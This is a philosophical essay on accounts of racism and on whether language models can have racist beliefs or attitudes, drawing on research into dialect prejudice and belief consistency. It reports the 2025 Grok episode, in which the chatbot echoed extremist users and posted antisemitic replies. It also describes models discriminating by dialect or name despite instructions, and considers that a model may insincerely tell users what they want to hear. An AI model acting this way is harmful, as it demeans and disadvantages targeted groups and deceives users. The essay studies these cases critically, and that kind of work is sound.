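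Joshua Glasgow's *Racism as Disrespect* (2009) defines something, whether a person, a belief, a law or a country, as racist if and only if it is disrespectful towards members of a racialised group as members of that group. Glasgow means the definition to cover a mortgage system that keeps one group poorer by rewarding wealth that another group acquired through slavery and segregation, even though nobody runs the system with a racist attitude. Pierce (2014), in *Structural Racism, Institutional Agency, and Disrespect*, objects that only a moral agent can show disrespect. An earthquake shows no disrespect to the people it kills, and Glasgow hasn't explained how a mortgage system differs from an earthquake in this regard.

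In an example of Glasgow's, a child copies an older brother and raises a middle finger at someone without knowing what the gesture means. Glasgow counts this as disrespectful, while Scott thinks it breaks a rule of etiquette but no moral rule. A model that reproduces a slur from its training text is in much the same position as the child, so anyone who accepts Glasgow's verdict can argue directly that the model's output is racist. That argument is only as strong as the verdict. The gesture is insulting because of a convention among people who understand it, and the child's family would probably explain the convention before blaming the child.

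The philosopher I. S. Peebles stays closer to Garcia in *Toward a Virtue-Based Account of Racism* (2024). According to Scott, Peebles keeps the infection model and the focus on vicious disregard, but holds that racist attitudes always involve some belief. Belief alone is not enough, since two people with all the same beliefs about a racial group may differ in what they emphasise, and this can make one of them racist and the other not.

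### Kindness, admiration and belief

Mills (2003), in *"Heart" Attack*, argues that racism does not require ill will. The obvious test of this claim is a benevolent racist. Blum, in *What Do Accounts of "Racism" Do?*, quotes Jefferson Davis, later president of the Confederacy, telling the US Senate in 1860 that slavery was merely a form of government for people unfit to govern themselves, and that these people were "not the objects of cruelty". If Davis sincerely believed this and wished enslaved people well, almost everyone would still call him a racist.

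Garcia replies that regarding people as inferior already shows disregard for them, and that the paternalist's kindness is a kind of abuse. Blum grants that the paternalist doesn't serve people's real interests, above all their interest in running their own lives. But misjudging someone's interests differs from being indifferent to them, and both differ from hatred. Garcia's list of five attitudes includes condescending concern, so his account is right about Davis. But it stretches "disregard" to cover a man who may think about other people's welfare constantly, so Blum's proposal of two separate vices seems the more natural description.

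Scott's example of a boxing coach is harder to explain as ill will or disregard. The coach believes that Black men are disposed to violence, and admires them for it. He treats the Black teenagers who come to his gym with particular warmth and respect, wishes them well, and doesn't look down on them. He still seems racist, apparently because he is so badly wrong about what Black people are like. Garcia separates racial prejudice from racism, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, so he could answer that the coach is merely prejudiced, even if his belief is racist in the sense that it is characteristic of racists. People who feel sure that the coach himself is racist will not accept this. If they are right, some racism is a matter of distorted thinking rather than a failure of goodwill.

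Shelby (2002), in *Is Racism in the "Heart"?*, argues that we can't identify racist attitudes without mentioning racist beliefs. Shelby uses the example of Peter and Andre to show that ill will is not sufficient for racism, and asks what it is to hate someone just because they are Black. In an invented case, a shopkeeper detests a Black customer, perhaps because the customer hasn't paid a bill or looks like a brother the shopkeeper hates. Before calling the hatred racial, we would normally look for a thought such as "they all steal". Without such a thought, it is hard to say what distinguishes racial hatred from hatred of a man who happens to be Black.

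Racial ill will does depend on some belief, since the shopkeeper must at least think of the customer as Black. But sorting people by race is not yet a racist belief, and Blum gives reasons to think that people can hate a group without holding one. Some people, asked why they dislike a group, can only say that they just do. Others dislike the group first and look for accusations afterwards. In 1999 a young white man named Benjamin Smith killed a Black man and a Korean American man and shot at several Jews, and the major American media called the murders racist before anyone knew what doctrines he held. Shelby, who treats racism as an ideology, also objects that Garcia's account hides how people can help sustain racial oppression without hating anyone. Garcia's extended sense covers people who give in to racists, but not those who only follow ordinary rules with unequal results.

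People can also experience conduct as racist even when it is unintentional. In *The Racial Veil*, Hernandez discusses the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon's remark that when white people talk down to Black people without meaning to offend, "it is precisely this absence of will", this casualness, that insults. Hernandez concludes that the wrong cannot lie in anyone's will. Garcia could answer that such casualness is itself a form of indifference or condescension, which seems right about a person. The same words from a language model need not express anyone's indifference, though the reader may find them just as insulting.

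### What a model could inherit

If a language model has no will, it can neither wish people ill nor fail to care about them as it should, so on Garcia's account it can't be racist in itself. It can still be racist derivatively. The five points of infection have fairly close counterparts in the model's history: people choose the training text, decide which behaviour to reward, write the instructions, deploy the model and decide whether to keep it running.

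The clearest case of racism as ill will is an employer who dislikes Black applicants and buys a screening system hoping it will reject them. If an engineer wrote a preference against Black applicants into the system's instructions and then left the company, the system would remain racist even if the colleagues still using it knew nothing about the preference.

Careless choice of data is a much less clear case. Suppose a developer never checked whether its filters removed too much African American English from the training text. This may be a sign of disregard, but only if someone had reason to check. Even then, as the cyclist's case shows, we need to know whether the developer was careless towards everybody, as one who checks nothing is. A developer who tests how the filters treat Scottish and Australian English, but never thinks African American English worth testing, gives much better evidence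 of race-based disregard.

The same comparison helps when a developer releases a model despite a known disparity. Suppose tests before release show the model rating speakers of African American English 30 points less hireable, about the gap that Törnberg measured, and speakers of a rural white dialect 10 points less hireable. If the developer delays the release to fix the smaller gap but leaves the larger one, the developer should have to explain why. The reason might be innocent. Perhaps the smaller gap took a day to fix and the larger one has no known fix. If the developer would have released the model with either gap, the decision shows contempt for job applicants in general. Regretting the disparity doesn't excuse the developer, because Garcia's list includes concern that never leads to action, provided that race explains the inaction.

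A model might also be infected by the racism of people who wrote its training text. Racists wrote a great deal of that text, and some of the model's associations surely derive from it. But if any causal descent from a racist attitude were enough, practically every language model would be racist, including those that treat all names alike. Garcia can resist this conclusion because he warns that causes may work in strange ways, so the connection has to be relevant. An act of racist violence, for example, may provoke a backlash that weakens racism. However, he gives no exact test of relevance, which leaves it unclear whether a model is racist if it absorbed a stereotype from thousands of hostile writers who had no part in building it.

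### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, published several antisemitic replies. Reuters reported that the replies suggested Hitler would be the best person to deal with hatred of white people, and that they linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism. xAI deleted posts and stopped Grok from replying in text.

In a statement four days later, xAI apologised and said the fault lay in a change to the code that feeds instructions to the chatbot, not in the underlying language model. The change had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to match the extremist views in some users' posts when it should have refused.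 Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate.

If the company's explanation is true, some users wrote out of hatred of Jews, and that hatred infected the chatbot's replies. This is enough to call many of the replies racist in the derivative sense. They would also count as racist regardless of their origin, since recommending Hitler as a remedy for Jews is so characteristic of antisemites. Blum reaches the same verdict for a different reason, holding that jokes, symbols and remarks can be racist in their own right, whatever the motive for using them.

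None of this yet makes the system racist. Blum warns against inferring from a racist remark that the speaker is racist, and it is doubtful that Grok's replies had a speaker at all. On the infection model, Grok itself, and not just its replies, is racist only if racial disregard shaped how people at xAI built, instructed or maintained it. The instruction about political correctness doesn't establish that. A person can enjoy offending the politically correct without any ill will towards Jews, though someone with such ill will might write the same line.

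Indifference is the more plausible charge, and xAI had already had a warning. In May 2025, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and promised stricter review and constant monitoring. Two months later, a few lines of instructions again had serious effects that nobody caught in time. That is good evidence of carelessness, but the carelessness was racist only if staff would have taken more care had the likely targets been different. The quick shutdown counts somewhat against indifference, although a company that cared only about its reputation would have acted just as fast.

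Public statements can't settle a question like this. An investigator would want to know who wrote the old instructions and why, whether anyone tested them on threads full of antisemitic posts, and what the managers replied if a tester warned of the danger.

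## Racism as belief or distorted thinking

If the boxing coach is a racist although he wishes Black teenagers well, the fault must lie in how he thinks. According to doxastic accounts, personal racism is always a fault in how a person thinks, but the philosophers who hold these accounts disagree about what kind of fault it is. The strictest version requires beliefs that resist evidence. The most permissive requires only a mental state about race that distorts other thoughts and feelings about race, a condition that a program might meet much more easily.

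### Beliefs that resist evidence

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah set out the strict version of this view in a 1990 essay, "Racisms", which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Extrinsic, Intrinsic & Cultural Racisms* (2014) quotes at length. Appiah begins with racialism, the belief that humanity divides into a few races, each with an inherited essence that explains more than its members' skin colour, hair and facial features. He thinks racialism is false, but that believing it is an intellectual mistake rather than a moral one. An extrinsic racist also believes that this essence makes members of some race dishonest or unintelligent, for example, and treats them worse for that reason. An intrinsic racist thinks someone's race is itself a reason to prefer or reject them, whatever they are like.

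Holding such beliefs is not quite enough to make someone a racist. Someone who grew up in a remote place might have heard only falsehoods about a racial group, and might drop them on seeing better evidence. Appiah finds it odd to call this person a racist. He uses the term "racial prejudice" for a systematic failure to collect and weigh evidence about race, perhaps out of self-interest or self-deception. More information would correct the first person's beliefs, but a prejudiced person would also have to learn to notice what is distorting their judgement.

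Intrinsic racists fit this account badly because they may have no facts wrong. Appiah answers that they misunderstand morality. MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with the example of promises. You may give your mother a birthday present and your professor none, but you have to keep your promises to both. Someone who thinks race can affect such obligations has gone wrong morally as well as intellectually, so even the strictest account of racism as belief is not purely about belief.

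Requiring a belief in racial essences is also a problem. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu imagines someone who won't hire a Korean dog walker because of a false belief that Koreans eat dogs. This person may think the difference is entirely cultural and have no view about inherited traits, but the refusal still looks racist.

Appiah's position has changed since 1990. In a 2021 lecture reported by MIT News, he called racism an ideology that oppresses people of one racial identity or preserves unfair advantages for those of another. In *What Is Racism?* (2024), he keeps belief in inherited racial essences as part of that ideology, along with the belief that some races are superior. He still regards racialism by itself as only an intellectual error. Webster objects in *Moral Status of Believing in Races* (2024) that believing in racial essences is already stereotyping, because it means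 crediting people's race for what they chose or worked at. Webster imagines a world where people think one race is especially honest, another especially brave and another especially kind, and value all three qualities equally. They don't rank the races, but they would still attribute a woman's bravery to her race even if she had trained herself to be brave.

### Beliefs that sustain injustice

Scott argues that racist beliefs can be rational, using the case of a child in an isolated community where parents, teachers and neighbours are all racist and the child almost never encounters evidence against their views. The child may reason as carefully as anyone could and conclude that Black people are dangerous. Later experience may do little to correct this belief, because stereotypes are usually loose generalisations. Meeting one peaceful Black man doesn't refute "Black people are dangerous",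 just as meeting a three-legged dog doesn't refute "dogs have four legs". On Appiah's 1990 account, the child has false beliefs but no racial prejudice.

Shelby's account gives a different answer because it depends on what beliefs do rather than how people came to hold them. In a 2016 definition that Basu quotes, Shelby describes racism as an ideology, meaning a widely held set of beliefs and implicit judgements that misrepresent important facts about society and thereby create or maintain injustice. The belief that Black people are dangerous meets this definition in societies where it is common and helps to excuse harsh policing, whether or not a particular believer reasoned well.

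The definition also covers minor incidents. Webster, a Korean New Zealander, reports that other diners often mistake her for a waiter. Blum would want a milder word than "racist" for many incidents like this one. Shelby replies that such incidents add up to a heavy burden on their victims, and that calling them racist reminds everyone else how serious their combined effect is.

However, Shelby ties racism to what a whole society believes, which makes it hard to explain racists whose society doesn't share their views. Scott points out that if white supremacy had never spread beyond a small group, its members would still have been racists. Someone might also swap the usual stereotypes about Indians and Jews, applying each set to the other group. No widespread ideology contains that belief, and it may support no existing injustice, but it seems as racist as the ordinary version. Shelby could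 answer that he is explaining racism as a social force, not every individual case. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what makes a person a racist.

### Attitudes that distort

In the 2025 article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* that introduced the boxing coach, Scott argues that how racist a person is depends only on the number and significance of that person's biasing attitudes about racial groups. Such an attitude must be at least partly cognitive and must tend to pull the person's other attitudes about racial groups away from the truth.

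"Partly cognitive" covers much more than belief. Someone might sincerely say that they wouldn't claim to believe Black people are violent, but that Black people do kind of seem to be. Philosophers call this state a "seeming", and Scott thinks it can make a person more racist. Being 70% confident that white people are the superior race can do the same, as can fearing Black people without having any explicit opinion about them. A racist outlook can also consist of several beliefs that aren't racist individually, such as that a group tends to have some physical feature, that people with this feature tend to have some habit, and that the habit is objectionable.

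To explain how a fear or a desire can depart from truth, Scott relies on a common view that emotions present their objects in a certain way. Fear presents something as dangerous, so fear of a harmless person misrepresents that person. A follower of Garcia will object that the worst thing about hating people for their race seems to be wishing them harm, and that the hatred's inaccuracy seems a minor fault by comparison. Scott can partly accommodate this objection, because the harm an attitude tends to cause adds to its significance, but only if the attitude distorts something.

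An attitude's significance depends on how it tends to affect the thinking of anyone who holds it, regardless of their opportunities to act on it. A violent racist is no less racist while recovering from a broken leg. Someone who deeply hates Asians but lives where there are none is more racist than someone who lives in a mostly Asian city and is mildly suspicious of them. If a biased résumé screener could be racist in this sense at all, running it on a million applications instead of ten would make it more harmful but not more racist.

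Because significance comes in degrees, a person can be a little racist without being a racist. Scott imagines someone who learns dozens of slightly wrong statistics about Black people from a bad textbook. The errors are so small that this person draws nearly the same conclusions as someone with the right figures. They therefore hardly count toward making the person a racist, whereas a single visceral hatred would be enough.

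The account can handle the cases of the coach, the isolated child and the eccentric who swaps stereotypes. It also does not count as racist someone who shuns Black people only to placate a dangerous, racist family. This person may behave exactly like a racist but doesn't think like one. Scott concludes that only biased thinking, not biased conduct alone, makes someone a racist.

### The waiter's statistics and the sober spouse

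In an example from Basu, a waiter named Spencer believes that the Black diner in his section will tip worse than the white diners. He bears no one ill will. He cites real studies showing that Black diners tip less on average, and says the facts can't be racist.

One reply is that a group average is weak evidence about any one diner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of Black diners and 40% of white diners tip less than a certain amount. A waiter who expects every Black diner to tip less than that and every white diner to tip more will be wrong about four in ten people in each group. Scott mentions recent work arguing that reasoning from statistics to individuals like this may be faulty. But Spencer might believe only that a low tip is more likely from a Black diner, which his evidence supports. On Scott's account, that belief is racist only if it distorts Spencer's other attitudes,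 for instance by making him quicker to think Black customers rude. Basu describes a similar danger, in which a belief that is harmless on its own reinforces a bias the person already has. It seems right to look for this kind of distortion in a program too, since a program that has learned an accurate correlation may still apply it where it doesn't belong.

Basu thinks such explanations are incomplete, and that Spencer also wrongs the diner simply by believing what he does. In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) argue that one person can wrong another by what they believe about them, apart from anything they do before or after forming the belief. They describe someone with a drinking problem who has been sober for eight months and resists the wine at a work reception, where a visitor spills some on this person's sleeve. At home the spouse smells it and, understandably, concludes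 that the person has been drinking. If the spouse went on believing this, it would not be enough for them to apologize for showing suspicion or for jumping to conclusions. Basu and Schroeder infer that the spouse needs to apologize for the belief itself.

Critics can reply that beliefs can't wrong anyone because nobody chooses them. On this view, evidence moves our beliefs much as the weather moves a tornado. A tornado that flattens only one house on a street may make the owner feel singled out, but it wrongs nobody. Basu and Schroeder answer that philosophers dispute both whether we lack the relevant control over our beliefs and whether we need it to be accountable for them.

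They also face the problem that a well-supported belief seems to need no apology. Someone who breaks a promise to meet for lunch in order to be with a dying father has done nothing wrong, and good evidence would seem to excuse a belief in the same way. They answer that morality affects how much evidence a belief needs. The smell of wine might justify an idle guess about a stranger, but it doesn't justify the spouse's belief, because so much is at stake between the couple. Philosophers call this effect "moral encroachment". Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, separates it from the claim that beliefs can wrong people, so an objection to one need not refute the other.

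*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* accepts that beliefs seem to wrong people in such cases, but argues that we should resist that impression and that only some related ideas are defensible. Much of the case that beliefs can wrong people rests on which apologies would feel adequate, and people differ on that. The examples show that we mind what others think of us even when they never act on it, but this doesn't establish that the thought wrongs us.

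*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) extends the idea to software. The COMPAS program, which courts have used to predict reoffending, gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third. One co-author finds it intuitive that the score itself wronged Borden, but the other doesn't share that intuition for a case where nobody ever saw the score or acted on it. Ma and Valton suggest that we might call the wrong "shmoxastic" if such programs have only belief-like states, and they suspect that whether a program can wrong anyone depends on what kind of agency it has.

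Other defences of doxastic wronging are harder to extend to algorithms. *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (2018) explains the wrong by treating beliefs as ways of relating to one another, which depend on whether we treat others as people whose thoughts we have to take into account. COMPAS probably doesn't relate to anybody in this way. *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry* (2023) argues that full beliefs can wrong people but degrees of confidence can't, partly because adjusting one's confidence doesn't close a question as forming a belief does. A risk score and the probability that a language model assigns to the word "reject" both look more like degrees of confidence than full beliefs.

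Even if a program could wrong someone by what it believes, it wouldn't necessarily be racist. The spouse's mistake has nothing to do with race, and Basu explicitly defers the question of which beliefs are racist and why.

### Implicit bias

Many people who sincerely believe in racial equality show signs of a different attitude in quick tests. In the implicit association test, people sort faces and words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Most white Americans are faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones. In another test, the experimenter flashes a face for about 75 milliseconds and then asks how attractive a Chinese character is. White Americans typically rate the character lower after a Black face. Levy (2016), in *Am I a Racist?*, admits to moderate bias on the association test and asks whether someone like that is a racist.

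If racism is a matter of belief, the answer depends on whether implicit attitudes are beliefs. They don't respond to evidence as beliefs should. In one experiment, people read that one invented group did mostly good things and another mostly bad, then learned that the experimenters had mixed up the two. Their stated opinions reversed, but their implicit attitudes stayed the same. In another, people avoided sugar from a jar labelled "not poison", apparently because they reacted to the word "poison" despite the "not". But implicit attitudes also do more than link one idea to another. People will pay extra for a sweater that a celebrity has worn, but less if it has since been washed, even though they think well of clean laundry. Levy places implicit attitudes midway between associations and beliefs.

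On a behavioural account, whether someone is racist depends on what they are disposed to do. One review of the research found that scores on the association test explain only 2.2% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, a correlation of 0.148. A rival review found a correlation of 0.236, which explains about 5.6%. In both, stated attitudes predicted behaviour much better. In the 2008 US presidential election, people high in implicit but low in explicit prejudice tended to stay at home or vote for a third party, while people high in both voted for John McCain over Barack Obama. Levy warns that small effects still matter, since across some 38 million Black Americans they could mean many thousands of discriminatory acts a day.

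An affective account looks for feelings such as hatred or contempt, and the feelings involved in implicit bias are too mild to count. You can be slightly anxious around someone and still want their life to go well, which is hard to combine with hating them. So Levy's answer to whether an egalitarian with implicit biases is a racist is much the same on all three accounts. It is an emphatic "no", but the biases also justify a tentative "yes", and such a person may be "a little bit racist".

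The philosophers Jules Holroyd and Daniel Kelly argue that implicit attitudes belong to a person's character because we can influence them indirectly, for example by changing our surroundings. Levy replies that such methods have weak effects that seldom last. Scott's account provides a better objection to Levy, whose emphatic "no" is based on the person's egalitarian beliefs. If racism depends only on biasing attitudes, good beliefs matter only as far as they stop the biases from distorting what the person thinks and feels. Someone with excellent principles and a great many implicit biases could therefore be a racist. Levy and Scott should agree about a person with only mild biases, and Scott cites Levy in support of the view that some minimal biases can't make anyone a racist.

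Levy excuses people because their sincere beliefs guide most of what they do. This reasoning does not automatically extend to a language model that generates statements supporting equality but links African American English with unwelcome traits. Nobody can assume that those statements guide the model's decisions to the same extent, and some models discriminated in résumé tests despite being instructed not to, which gives some reason for doubt.

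### What a language model would need

Appiah's early account of racism is the hardest for a language model to satisfy. To be racist, the model would have to believe something about racial groups and keep believing it despite evidence against it. How hard it is to meet the belief condition depends on what counts as a belief. Ma and Valton suggest that a belief is, roughly, a state that disposes a system to reason and act as if some claim were true. By that standard, a program that scores loan applications may already have beliefs.

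Resistance to evidence is harder to identify in a model than in a person. A model's parameters usually stay the same while people use it, so a correction in one conversation may not carry over to the next. If the model fails to retain corrections about tax law as often as corrections about race, that failure is not a sign of racial prejudice. A model that accepted corrections on every subject except the supposed criminality of Black people would look much more like Appiah's prejudiced person.

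Shelby's definition includes implicit judgements as well as beliefs, so belief-like content could be enough to meet it. But the content would have to belong to a widely held ideology and help sustain an injustice. A model could also spread an ideology without holding any part of it, as a printing press can.

Scott's account requires only a state about race that distorts other states about race. That state need only be "quasi-representational", which means that we can assess it for accuracy as if it represented something. Some philosophers deny that emotions, or even beliefs, represent anything by their own nature. On one such view, believing that it is raining consists in being disposed to take an umbrella, to agree that it is raining, and so on. Scott uses the weaker condition so that the account of racism doesn't depend on whether these philosophers are right.

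Scott applies this to biases of the kind Johnson describes, which are not stored as beliefs. The program that sorted people by age had a bias of this kind. If the pattern in a person's judgements gives their bias enough content to count, it is hard to see why the same pattern in a program would not. But in *Racist Perception*, Scott (2026) leaves open whether a bias that doesn't represent race can make a person racist. Requiring a bias to represent race would exclude many programs, but it would also excuse some people whose judgements reliably follow a racial stereotype.

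The definition also requires the state to distort other states, because someone who shuns Black people to placate a racist family acts in a biased way but has no racist attitude. In a résumé screener, a Black name might lower an internal estimate of the applicant's competence, which then makes "advance" less likely. Or the name might make "advance" less likely directly, without changing any estimate of the applicant. Only in the first screener does a bias about race distort another judgement about the applicant. Both screeners could reject exactly the same people, so an employer couldn't tell from the decisions which kind it was using.

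Even the first pattern can occur in an ordinary spreadsheet. Suppose an insurer's spreadsheet has a cell with a false accident rate for Black drivers, and formulas that use this cell to calculate every other entry about them. The cell is about a racial group, we can assess it for accuracy, and it distorts other entries about the same group. Taken literally, the definition implies that the spreadsheet has a racist attitude, which is implausible. Scott can avoid this result because the definition is meant for persons, and Scott judges algorithms by their outcomes. But then the word "attitude" adds the requirement that the state belong to something that thinks. Allowing quasi-representational states answers the objection that nothing inside a language model really represents race. Someone could accept that answer and still deny that the model is racist, on the grounds that it has no more of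 a mind than the spreadsheet.

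## Whether language models have beliefs, intentions or racial attitudes

People disagree about whether language models, which can argue a point and carry out a long plan, have minds. Several philosophers have applied existing theories of belief and intention to these models. Racial attitudes raise a further question, because a system could have beliefs about chess and tax law without having any about race.

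### What beliefs and intentions require

Dispositionalists hold that a belief consists in a set of tendencies. Someone who believes that the last train leaves at eleven, for example, will tend to leave a party by half past ten, hurry a friend along, and look for a taxi at midnight. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, distinguish a narrow version of this view, which counts only behaviour and further thoughts, from a wide version, which also counts conscious experiences, such as alarm on noticing that it is five to eleven. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends the wide version, on which a system that did everything a believer does but felt nothing would be a borderline case of belief.

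A belief leads to behaviour only in combination with a desire. A guest who believes the train is about to leave will still let it go if she wants to stay in town. Many dispositionalists therefore define belief and desire together. On their view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if the belief were true.

Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them makes good sense of its behaviour. To avoid implying that thermometers have beliefs, Dennett adds that this treatment must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A spreadsheet fails this condition because anyone who can read its formulas can predict the value of every cell.

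Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske treat behaviour as only evidence of belief. In their view, believing that the train leaves at eleven requires an internal state that represents the train as leaving at eleven and plays the right part in reasoning and action.

An intention requires a settled plan as well as a belief and a desire. The guest may know when the train leaves and want to catch it, but still be undecided. She forms the intention to catch it when she settles on a plan that guides what she does next, including if something goes wrong. An interpretationist can credit a system with an intention if such a plan best explains its behaviour. A representationalist will also require an internal state that represents the plan and guides the system's actions.

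### How language models fare

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world. Their main example is a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Memorised games can't explain the model's play, because the model did equally well after an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training.

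Tree rings carry information about a tree's age without representing it, so Goldstein and Levinstein require more for representation than carrying information. They add four conditions from other theories: the internal states must affect the output, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process, such as training. They argue that language models meet all four. One objection is that training rewards only predicting the next word. They answer that representing the world can help with prediction, just as some grasp of physics helps to predict the next word of a physics textbook.

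Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about beliefs and intentions, which also require stable dispositions to act. The best evidence comes from coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software over many steps. Such an agent often writes a plan, follows it, and revises it when a test fails. An interpretationist can naturally say that the agent believes a file contains an error and intends to fix it. However, the agent gets its goal from the user's instructions and usually starts each session with no memory of the last. Its training and instructions may also give it competing tendencies with nothing to unify them. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question remains open.

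Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more confident about agents with lasting memories. They describe a simulated town called Smallville, where each inhabitant consisted of a language model and a record of its observations, goals and plans. One inhabitant, given the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used the answers in its planning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that almost every theory they consider implies that such agents can have beliefs and desires. A résumé screener that reads one application, returns one word and keeps no record is a far weaker candidate, at least for intentions.

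Another philosopher, Grace Helton, argues that a state is a belief only if its holder can change it in response to strong contrary evidence. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, which seems to rule out beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still take in corrections during a conversation, so its temporary states in that conversation could be beliefs even if the parameters contain none. If so, any stubborn beliefs of the kind Appiah once thought essential to racism would be found within a single conversation.

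### The model as an actor

A model can write a bigot's speech in one conversation and a civil rights lawyer's in the next, and small changes in a question can change the model's answer. In a 2023 article, *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued that we should think of a chatbot as playing characters. Just as an actor who plays a murderer doesn't intend to kill anyone, a model that plays a helpful assistant may not believe what the assistant says.

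Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the different performances, in which case some of what the model says is insincere.

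The replies have different implications for racism. xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts to a few lines of instructions, not to the underlying language model. If each conversation creates its own agent, the agents that wrote those posts might have had antisemitic attitudes that the model in general lacks. If the model is always trying to please, it may have had no attitude towards Jews at all and written whatever the users seemed to want.

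Human actors have beliefs apart from their roles, so a sceptic who compares models to actors must also claim that models have nothing comparable. Researchers can test part of that claim by checking whether anything stays constant when a model answers very different questions about the same subject.

### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used three kinds of problem: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They collected 500 cases of each kind and asked every model sixteen questions for each case.

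Three of the questions asked how likely something was, for example that a patient had the disease. The other thirteen asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Some decisions came with a stated threshold or a stated penalty for each kind of mistake, and some were bets. One bet gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not. It breaks even on average when the probability of disease is one third, so it is worth taking above that. A model that puts the probability at 60% but declines this bet doesn't seem to act on its own estimate.

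Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all sixteen answers with a single number, z, between 0 and 1. It stands for how strongly the model believes that this patient has the disease. For each yes-or-no decision they assumed a simple relationship:

log-odds of answering "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The values of a and b can differ between questions, but b must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder fitted these values on some cases. In new cases, they estimated z from a model's three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. These predictions could succeed only if the likelihood answers and the decisions had something in common.

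The method predicted the answers of highly capable models well. It ranked two cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time, and its predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. The predictions also remained accurate for kinds of problem and styles of question that the researchers had not used to fit the method. They were much less accurate for less capable models. Those models also tended to require a higher probability when a choice took the form of a bet, an effect that had largely disappeared in the strongest model.

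Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, but not necessarily early models. A model's size may matter as much as its age, since some of the weakest models they tested were small rather than old.

They also asked whose beliefs these are. They had two of the models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Different conversations with one model therefore tend to share beliefs, but a conversation can develop its own.

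An interpretationist should find these results impressive. A representationalist can treat them as a reason to look for the internal state that z measures. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The patient profiles included race, but the study did not examine racial judgements, so it does not show whether a model with steady beliefs about kidney disease also has steady beliefs about Black people.

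### Judging people by their dialect

The best-known evidence of racial attitudes in language models comes from much older systems. Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise method, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' traits. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this method to twelve models, including versions of GPT-2 and GPT-4. They paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English with a translation into standard English. One version might begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities that a model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy".

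The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' associations with the dialect were even less favourable than the views of African Americans that people expressed in 1933. But when a prompt named African Americans, most of the models produced associations more favourable than any the human studies recorded. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article, lists the top five adjectives for each model. GPT-4 gave "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" for African Americans, and "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant" for people who wrote in the dialect.

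The dialect also affected the models' decisions. When Hofmann and colleagues had them match people to occupations, the models linked standard English with psychologists, professors and economists, and African American English with cooks, soldiers and guards. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

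Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger models were better at processing the dialect, but their output was more prejudiced against people who used it.

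These results show a consistent difference in how a model responds to two versions of the same message. They don't show what a model would do in a real court, because no reasonable procedure would convict someone because of an unrelated tweet. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text full of errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not adequately explain the pattern.

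A role-play theorist might offer another explanation, at least for GPT-2, which only continues text. If GPT-2 gives "lazy" a high probability, it may just be predicting what people on the internet tend to write, as a pollster can predict that voters will call a group lazy without agreeing with them. This explanation is less convincing for GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained to answer questions.

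### Unbiased answers and biased associations

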